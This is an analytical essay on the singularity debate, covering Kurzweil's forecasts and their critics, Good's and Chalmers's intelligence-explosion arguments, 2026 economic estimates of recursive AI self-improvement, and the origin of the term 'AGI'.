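Kurzweil derived the dates from an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He knew that hardware alone would not think, and allowed until 2029 to develop the software, which he hoped to do mainly by scanning the brain and copying its design.

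### The exchange with Paul Allen

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this schedule in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, they argued, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding it in detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, because "we are just scraping the surface" of human cognition, as Allen and Greaves wrote (reprinted in alfin2200, 2011).

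They did not expect that acceleration, because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, so each further step takes more work. In his equations, Kurzweil assumed that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If discoveries instead get harder in proportion to what people already know, then dW/dt = c₂V/W. Since V = c₁W, knowledge grows at the constant rate c₁c₂, which is linear rather than exponential growth. The outcome depends on how quickly discoveries get harder, which neither side measured.

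Kurzweil replied within days. He began *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) by complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. The complaint was fair, as the book has a long chapter of replies to critics, with sections on software and the complexity of the brain. Allen and Greaves had also misread the essay. In their opening, which MetaFilter's *The Singularity and the economy* (2011) reproduced, they attributed to both Vinge and Kurzweil the view that we "cannot even rationally guess" what life would be like after the singularity. Vinge held that view, but Kurzweil had written in the essay that people could make meaningful statements about it.

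Kurzweil did answer some of Allen and Greaves's points. They had said that his law of accelerating returns was not a law of physics and could stop holding. He compared it to the behaviour of a gas, in which physicists can predict the pressure but not the path of any one molecule. The comparison explains how many unpredictable inventions can produce a smooth trend. It gives less reason to expect the trend to last, because physicists can derive the gas laws from mechanics, while Kurzweil had only past examples.

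To show that software improves too, Kurzweil cited a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But Allen and Greaves were asking how anyone would write a program that could do things no program could yet do, and solving the same problem faster doesn't answer that question.

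Allen and Greaves were hardly discussing the same thing as Kurzweil when they wrote about the brain's complexity. They meant how much scientists would have to learn before they understood the brain. Kurzweil answered that the genome, after compression, holds only some tens of millions of bytes, far too few to specify every connection in the brain separately. He concluded that the brain must repeat a fairly simple design many times. He may be right, but a brain built that way could still be hard to understand, just as people have studied chess for centuries even though its rules fit on a page.

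Both sides, like many other people, expected progress to depend heavily on brain science. SelfAwarePatterns' *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) still argued that nobody was likely to build a mind before understanding how natural ones work, and that a typical neuroscientist would put that understanding at least a century away. Engineers instead built language models by the route Allen and Greaves had listed last, training large networks on huge amounts of text without a detailed theory of the brain. In 2001 Kurzweil had mentioned networks that learn by reading documents, but he thought copying the brain was the more compelling plan. He predicted what machines would soon do more accurately than his critics, but was about as wrong as they were about how engineers would get there.

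### How the predictions turned out

In 2010 Kurzweil graded the predictions for 2009 that he had made in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He scored 86 per cent of the 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then asked volunteers to judge the same forecasts, and they found roughly as many wrong as right. When he repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. Kurzweil had expected, for example, that by then people would rarely use paper books and would wear three-dimensional displays in their glasses and contact lenses.

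The two gradings differ partly because the predictions were loosely worded. In the 2001 essay Kurzweil predicted that by the 2010s computers would read without human help and understand the text. By 2019 programs could answer questions about a passage well enough to match people on some tests. Ana and Ben would have to rephrase the question of whether the programs understood the passage before they could settle it.

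His hardware forecasts are easier to check. He said that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's capacity in 2010. The fastest machines did so in 2012 or 2013, which is impressive for a forecast made in 2001. He did worse on cheap computers, forecasting that $1,000 would buy 20,000 trillion calculations a second in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600 in 2022 (close to $1,000 in 2001 money), does about 83 trillion standard calculations a second, or some 660 trillion at the low precision that AI programs often use. His forecast was therefore too high by a factor of 30 to 240, depending on the precision.

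Critics also made mistakes. The NESS (2010), a sceptics' blog, agreed that information technology was accelerating but accused Kurzweil of cherry-picking his examples. It cited speech recognition, Kurzweil's own field, as an example of diminishing returns. Within a few years, neural networks had sharply cut error rates and people were dictating to their phones.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is still open. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges questioning it in writing could not tell it from a person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. The bet requires interviews lasting hours, which are much harder to pass. Still, 2029 sounded eccentric in 2005, and some heads of AI companies now give earlier dates.

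### Mockery from both directions

In Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, a character dismisses the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", after the evangelical belief that God will lift the faithful into heaven before the world's last troubles. The phrase caught on, usually as "the rapture of the nerds". When the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted much of its June 2008 issue to the singularity, it ran an article called "Waiting for the Rapture", though it also gave Vinge space to defend the idea. Sceptics in the issue mocked a forecast that brain implants and similar devices would let people send thoughts to a computer at the speed of speech by 2020. Enthusiasts had extrapolated this from an increase from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. In 2023 a paralysed woman with electrodes in her brain reached 62 words a minute, a bit under half the speed of conversation,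 so the enthusiasts were too early, but their idea was not silly.

In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science writer John Horgan responded to people who took Kurzweil seriously because clever and successful people did. He wrote that he knew clever Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith made resurrection and reincarnation no more credible. He was right that having clever admirers doesn't prove a claim. Erik Sofge went further in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* and called the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative". In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate on the website io9, George Dvorsky answered Sofge that technology really might escape our understanding and control. He also appealed, less convincingly, to the predictive power of science fiction.

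Kurzweil attributed his critics' disagreement to "linear thinking". When a reviewer remarked that only an ostrich could have bet against him in 1990, he wrote to Commentary that the reviewer was being an ostrich now. Explaining disagreement this way meant he did not have to ask whether a critic had a specific reason to expect a slowdown.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, ridiculed both sides of the debate in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), dividing them into two churches. The Church of Singularitarians holds three dogmas: that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well come to dominate humanity, and that the present generation must prevent it or make it benign. The Church of AItheists holds that computers only shuffle symbols, that this can never amount to thought, and that there is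 therefore nothing to discuss. Floridi placed the philosopher John Searle among the AItheists, who he thought were overreacting to the Singularitarians. He repeated the scheme for general readers in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), where he recommended "the boring middle".

He took a middle position, holding that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible". He also argued that machines "no cleverer than a toaster" were changing society anyway, because people had rebuilt their surroundings to suit the machines. This second argument holds up well. A dishwasher outperforms a person at the sink without knowing anything about dishes, and many systems that sort job applicants or set prices also work without understanding the task.

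Floridi's scheme poorly describes the people he was mocking. The second and third dogmas fit those who fear superintelligence, such as Yudkowsky, but Kurzweil expects it to go well. Floridi also called the doctrine irrefutable and said that its believers leave the timing vague, but Kurzweil had published two dates and staked money on one of them. Floridi offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, before July 2018. He was right that none would, but his confidence that nobody had any idea how to begin building such systems looks less justified now.

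Such mockery also obscured the differences between the three claims that Yudkowsky had separated. A contributor to *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a page on an AI discussion forum, recalled finding the singularity on a list of pseudosciences, seeing Kurzweil's exponential graphs and dismissing all the related ideas. Yet the contributor still believed at the time that AI was achievable and would have a profound effect. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson avoided that mistake in *The Singularity Is Far*. He agreed that superintelligent machines might exist within a century, but thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed and did not think it excused neglecting war, poverty or the climate.

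### Testing the religious comparison

Much of the singularity's likeness to religion comes from Kurzweil himself. His 2005 book has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", a section on "The Singularity as Transcendence" and a final epoch of history in which "The Universe Wakes Up". His father died of a heart attack at fifty-seven. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has traced his interest in future technology to that loss and is certain that his father will be back. He regards a person as a "mind file" that nobody has yet backed up.

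Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the popular books of Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both groups of writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and a decaying body, and expected a perfect new world and new bodies that would not die. The modern writers expect evolution and technology, rather than God, to bring this about.

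The anthropologist Beth Singler studied two groups. The first was transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, at a conference in Britain. One speaker urged the audience to abolish suffering, not merely write articles about it. When Singler suggested that the organisers' search for an ultimate good sounded rather like talk of God, they strongly denied it. The second group was LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, where 84 per cent of those who answered a 2016 survey question on religion held no religious views. In 2010 a member had argued there that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying that the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Other members themselves noticed that the argument resembled Pascal's wager, which holds that even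 a small chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God.

So communities that reject religion can still share its hopes, its dread and its demand for personal commitment. This can help explain why the singularity attracts money and devotion, and why its followers find it hard to give up. But the people Singler studied did not all believe what Kurzweil believes, and a study of what a belief does for people is not designed to test whether it is true.

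Some critics draw a further conclusion. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets*, an attack from 2020 on people who fear superintelligence, complains that they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous disaster, so that "what begins in rationalism ends in faith". That is a good objection to anyone who really argues from a tiny probability. It fails against people who think the probability is large, and they need a different answer. (Later critics grouped singularitarians with several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL.)

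Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, makes the inference most openly. Thelot lists six stages that religious apocalypses share: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Warnings about AI follow the same stages, so Thelot concludes that they should matter less to policy and interest us more as a sign of old anxieties. But Thelot's examples of a rescue include scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. A real asteroid warning would fit the pattern very well, and astronomers would still judge it by calculating the orbit, whatever its resemblance to a religious apocalypse. In 2022 NASA took the danger seriously enough to crash a spacecraft into a small asteroid as practice for changing one's path.

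Thelot also points to a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. That record is a good reason to ignore new dates taken from scripture. It counts less against Kurzweil, because he based his dates on the price of computing, and the parts of his forecast that can be checked have turned out partly right.

The comparison with religion can still help us judge Kurzweil's claims. He hopes to see his dead father again, which gives him a motive to mark his own forecasts generously. That is a reason to trust Armstrong's volunteers over Kurzweil's 86 per cent, and to examine his claims about defeating death more closely than his claims about chips. If he would have predicted the singularity whatever the evidence, his prediction is not evidence for or against it, and we have to go back to the trends and arguments themselves. Many people who now expect a singularity rely on I.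 J. Good's older argument about machines that improve themselves, rather than on Kurzweil's curves.

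## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

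I. J. Good wanted an intelligence explosion to happen, and he opens his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often leave out.

Unlike Kurzweil's argument, Good's doesn't depend on the price of computing, but Good didn't specify how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long it would take to design. A machine might design a slightly better successor, which designs a very slightly better one, until the improvements are too small to matter. Good also compared the machine with one person at a time, while the big AI companies employ thousands. A machine that was better at design than each employee might still be worse than all of them working together, unless its owners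 could afford to run thousands of copies.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, laid out Good's reasoning as premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

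1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so superintelligence in 2200 would fit the argument. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a ban.

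A listener at one of Chalmers's talks complained on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers refused to define his terms and that the proviso covered "anything that may get in the way". The published paper does define the terms, and it limits what the proviso covers. A law against building AI+ would be a defeater, but if improving AI became too hard, one of the premises would be false. Chalmers admits that shortages are hard to classify. If a machine can never get enough chips to build a successor, you could say that something prevented it from using its ability, or that it never had the ability.

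In 2012 the Journal of Consciousness Studies published 26 commentaries on the paper. Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*, where he counted about seven wholehearted sceptics and found that four of them had not really engaged with his premises. The computer scientist Drew McDermott said people should talk about environmental catastrophe and nuclear war instead, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said they should talk about our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

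### Reaching and passing human level

Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a system of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

Landgrebe and Smith would reject the first reason, and so would the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replied that his argument doesn't require an ordinary computer, because if the brain depends on some unusual physical process, people could build artificial systems that use it too. His argument also doesn't require that such a system really think or be conscious. He measured intelligence by behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently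 would transform the world either way.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler problem for the argument from evolution. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about the question would live on one of those planets, so our existence doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers thought there were partial answers, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, but from then on he relied mainly on the simulation argument.

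To get from human-level AI to AI+, Chalmers relied on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve. If engineers reach AI through machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Some methods are not extendible. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children but have no easy way to produce greater intelligence, and a perfect copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

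McDermott objected that nobody can extend a method without limit. Chalmers answered that he needed only a small extension, enough to pass the most intelligent human. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician, argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a mathematically more powerful class, and so could never create superintelligence. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the class of ordinary computers, so a machine could be much more intelligent than Einstein and still belong to that class.

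This premise is probably the best supported of the three. Chess and Go programs kept improving after they reached the level of the best players. But those games have exact rules, and the result of each game is always clear. AI systems may have more difficulty surpassing people at work where answers are hard to check.

### The step to superintelligence

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, a system 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the gains compound. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, steps of 10 per cent reach it in 49 generations, so the gains don't have to compound forever.

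Diminishing returns would break the thesis. Suppose a gain of 10 per cent allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every generation still improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. McDermott made this kind of objection, and Chalmers replied that he had defined the generations so that each must improve on the last by at least a fixed amount. That answers the objection logically, but we still don't know whether anyone can build such a series of machines. Chalmers agreed that this was the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

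Chalmers's thesis is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His one example was that the fairly small difference between Turing and an average human was enough to separate designing a computer from designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and yet much worse at designing machines. Finally, an intelligence explosion requires machines that can design other machines, and it isn't clear that Turing's computers could design anything. The example therefore fails, which leaves the thesis without much support but doesn't show that it is false.

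A teacher in an audience at Berkeley came up with a parody of Good's argument that Chalmers enjoyed. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because pupils' brains limit how much even a wonderful teacher can pass on. The parody doesn't refute Good, because engineers can give a machine more memory and chips. But it uses the same reasoning as his argument, so his "unquestionably" was too strong.

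### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a different objection in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He denied that intelligence is a quantity inside a brain that could be increased on its own. He argued that a human brain would not be much use in an octopus's body, and that people do most of their cleverest work with language, books, tools and institutions that other people made. He added that none of the billions of humans so far had designed a mind greater than their own, and inferred that a single brain can't do it.

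Eliezer Yudkowsky published a reply the same year. He compared humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third of the size. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has books and tools around it but doesn't become an engineer, so the brain itself matters a great deal. Chollet's argument from billions of failures is also weak, because someone using it in 1900 would have concluded that nobody could build an aeroplane.

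Chollet made a better argument about science. Scientists produce knowledge and instruments that help later scientists, so science already improves itself. There were far more physicists in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first, yet Chollet judged that physics had advanced about equally in both. In Yudkowsky's view, we can't infer from this history what happens when the researchers themselves improve, because physicists in both periods had the same kind of brain. He is right, but that leaves his side without historical evidence too. AlphaGo Zero is slight evidence for his view, since it surpassed centuries of human play within days without studying any human games. But it learned by playing millions of games against itself, and physicists can't run experiments that quickly.

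### Why the returns decide the matter

A simple equation shows how much depends on whether improvement gets harder. Let *I* be the level of machine intelligence, starting at 1, and let it grow according to

dI/dt = I^k

The number *k* stands for the returns to intelligence. When *I* doubles, the speed of improvement goes up by a factor of 2^k, which is about 1.4 if *k* is 0.5, 2 if *k* is 1, and 4 if *k* is 2. The solutions are:

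- k = 0.5: I = (1 + t/2)²
- k = 1: I = e^t
- k = 2: I = 1/(1 − t)

| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | undefined |

If *k* = 1, *I* grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *k* < 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *k* > 1, each doubling takes less time, and *I* becomes infinite at time 1/(*k* − 1).

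Yudkowsky's 1996 argument for a "speed explosion", which Chalmers quotes, is an example of *k* = 2. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research. Once the researchers are computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. That is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, and Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

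In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculated the rate at which AI improves by dividing the effort put into improving it by the difficulty of doing so. If machines supply effort in proportion to their intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, *k* is 1. He also described a case in which improvement gets easier as machines get smarter, which makes *k* equal to 2. He supported this case with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he supposed had taken roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, since keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He finds the same pattern in medicine, where a billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

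These figures show that ideas get harder to find, which pushes *k* down, but they don't show that *k* is below 1 for AI. Chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers, and in an intelligence explosion the machines would supply the extra research. So we need to know whether the machines' contribution would grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess and go, exponentially more computing has produced only a linear rise in the programs' ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had warned that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another.

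The equation leaves out AI companies' main practical concerns, including chips, electricity, data and experiments, and it combines all abilities into one number. It also keeps *k* fixed, though bottlenecks would lower it. For example, if machines did nine-tenths of a job instantly and the last tenth took as long as ever, the whole job would be only ten times faster.

### Refuting infinity

Critics often show that growth can't accelerate forever, but many proponents only claim that machine intelligence will increase greatly in a short time. In the equation, *I* reaches 100 after 0.99 units of time if *k* is 2, after 4.6 units if *k* is 1 and after 18 units if *k* is 0.5. The unit is the time machines would need to double their starting level if they kept working at their starting speed. With diminishing returns (*k* = 0.5), the hundredfold rise therefore takes 18 years if the unit is a year,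 but only 18 months if it is a month.

Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He rejects a much stronger claim, that the general intelligence of machines will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours and our fate rests with them. Some proponents have claimed this, and Chalmers's comparison with the mouse comes close to it. But Thorstad also says that exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. His example is intelligence that doubles every two years and so takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which most people would consider explosive.

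Chalmers was willing to settle for much less than infinity. He argued that a machine that did five years of the Manhattan Project's work every second would bring us close to a singularity, even if machines could never use better methods of thinking than ours. The economist Robin Hanson had complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because IQ scores already rise by three points a decade and culture develops too. Chalmers replied that three points a decade is only 90 points in three centuries. Thorstad, unlike Hanson, later found the same idea extraordinary. Chalmers and Thorstad could make their disagreement explicit by avoiding the word "explosion" and each stating by what multiple intelligence would increase, and in how many years.

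### The evidence of 2026

In 2026 some economists tried to measure the feedback directly. They first had to deal with the different meanings of "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people used the phrase for any feedback in which AI helps build better AI, which already exists. Others reserved it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development without human involvement.

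Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore asked a narrower question: would AI progress keep speeding up if companies stopped adding people and chips? They called this self-sustaining acceleration, and it corresponds to a *k* above 1. It happens when

r × s × c > 1

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms become more efficient when they need less computing to reach the same ability. The quantity *s* is how much an extra point of AI capability adds to research effort, and *c* is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. Capability means the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

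The economists estimated that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They put *c* at about 6.5, so *s* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9 per cent a point, well below 15, and the economists think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent a point.

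This is the best estimate so far, but it could easily be wrong. The highest figure that Cunningham and colleagues list for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the engineers' 9 per cent would then be enough. The threshold would be higher, however, if research effort is growing much faster than the economists assumed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which the value of each extra point was probably rising. METR researchers who worked on the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

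The companies' own figures show much heavier use of AI in research. Cunningham and colleagues report, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But merging more code doesn't necessarily mean making more progress, and spending measures only how much researchers used the agents.

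METR ran a more direct test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models the highly optimised program and budgets of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, AI agents have so far made only small contributions.

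*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Cunningham and Shetty note that AI can now contribute to research by itself, but that many observers say it is only picking the low-hanging fruit. A better robot would reach higher branches. An intelligence explosion would require each harvest to pay for enough improvement that the robot's reach grows faster than the remaining apples get higher.

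AI research might also speed up without much change elsewhere. Chalmers raised this possibility in 2010, when he asked whether machines might get ever better at programming without getting better at science or making peace. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because machines learn fastest where they can check their answers. They also expect short growth spurts. For example, if software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can double its speed only once, and further gains have to come from elsewhere.

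The forecasts people quote in this debate are often about different events. METR reported in August 2025 that experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and highly accurate forecasters 8 per cent, that growth in effective computing (which counts both chips and better algorithms) would speed up threefold by 2029. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast could be right alongside either of the others, because a system might build its successor unaided but take as long as people do now.

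Companies are still adding chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. Better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, so progress could accelerate even if the economists' condition is never met. Public opposition could also slow it. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers would have counted this as a motivational defeater, the kind of obstacle he thought most likely to prevent a singularity.

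## How AGI research went from a ridiculed label to a company goal

Several of the companies buying those chips now say openly that they want to build AGI. In 2000, very few researchers would have said so, and hardly anyone had heard the term.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He feared that self-replicating factories and thinking machines would let rival states build weapons so quickly that each would be tempted to strike first. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as running a mine or planning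 a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious or work like a brain. His definition is more exact than many later ones and, like OpenAI's later charter, emphasizes replacing people at work. But Gubrud presented the paper at a nanotechnology conference, and AI researchers didn't notice it.

The term "artificial general intelligence" came from a search for a book title, according to Goertzel (2011), *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel later said in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI* that he had never been fully in love with the term.

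Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the term because it implied that other systems were "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue. John Searle had also given "strong AI" another meaning, which concerned whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel liked that the word "general" echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He admitted that no real intelligence is completely general, which is close to Gopnik's objection, but thought some systems could be more general than others.

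Legg says he meant "AGI" as the name of a field of study. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), a Google DeepMind podcast interview, he recalled that people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive. They were now using the term to mean a kind of machine. That use needed a definition, and he thought it was perhaps a mistake not to have supplied one. He often finds that people whose timelines differ from his define AGI differently, and sometimes he agrees with them about what will happen.

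The publicity page for an earlier episode, DeepMind's *The road to AGI*, calls Legg "the man who coined the phrase". TIME more accurately credits Gubrud with the first use and Legg with thinking of it independently. Goertzel had acknowledged Gubrud too, though he got other details wrong. He dated the book to 2005 instead of 2007 (the year IBM also gives), and the second AGI conference, where he met Gubrud, to 2010 instead of 2009. These errors are minor, but much of the evidence about how other researchers treated the early AGI community consists of similar memories.

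### Why most researchers kept away

The founders of AI had wanted machines with general intelligence from the start, and had promised them too soon. After Lighthill's report, British funders cut their support for the field, and the American defence research agency ended a large speech-recognition programme in 1974. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists. Companies found these expensive to maintain, and in 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed. Researchers call these slumps "AI winters". John Markoff reported in the New York Times in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers".

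Researchers also had scientific reasons for caution. A doctoral student could spend three years reducing a speech recogniser's error rate and show the improvement, but nobody knew what three years of progress towards a general mind would look like. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess, which showed how little success at one task might carry over to others.

Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase." In an interview excerpted in *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), Legg said that AGI was still "lunatic fringe" around 2010 and that researchers would roll their eyes and walk away, though some of them later applied for jobs at his company.

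Both men come out of these stories well, so evidence from the time is a useful check. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a former president of the main American AI association, defended the goal in an article called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" The title implies that he expected readers to scoff. In 2009 a panel convened by the same association reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, though its members had taken the idea seriously enough to discuss it at length.

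Some researchers outside the AGI community felt insulted in turn. Joanna Bryson, now a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, was working in AI when the term "AGI" spread. She told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative" that arbitrarily divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on limited aims. Goertzel had rejected the term "weak AI" to avoid this kind of offence, but "narrow AI" is not much less insulting.

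Bryson also pointed out that many of the narrow projects later helped to advance machine intelligence, and the history of language models supports her point. AlexNet, which set off the neural network boom in 2012, only sorted photographs into categories. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate text. Meanwhile, the early AGI community was designing whole minds, such as Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS, but none of these designs has come near the breadth of a chatbot. In his survey of the field, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) still expects such designs to be useful, because he thinks language models learn inefficiently and making them bigger brings diminishing returns. But he agrees that large networks trained on huge amounts of data have dominated recent progress.

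### A conference and two companies

Goertzel, Wang and others held the first AGI conference at the University of Memphis in March 2008, a year after the book came out. The conference gave the community published proceedings and a yearly meeting but had little effect on the rest of the field. Investors did more than the conference to change AGI's standing.
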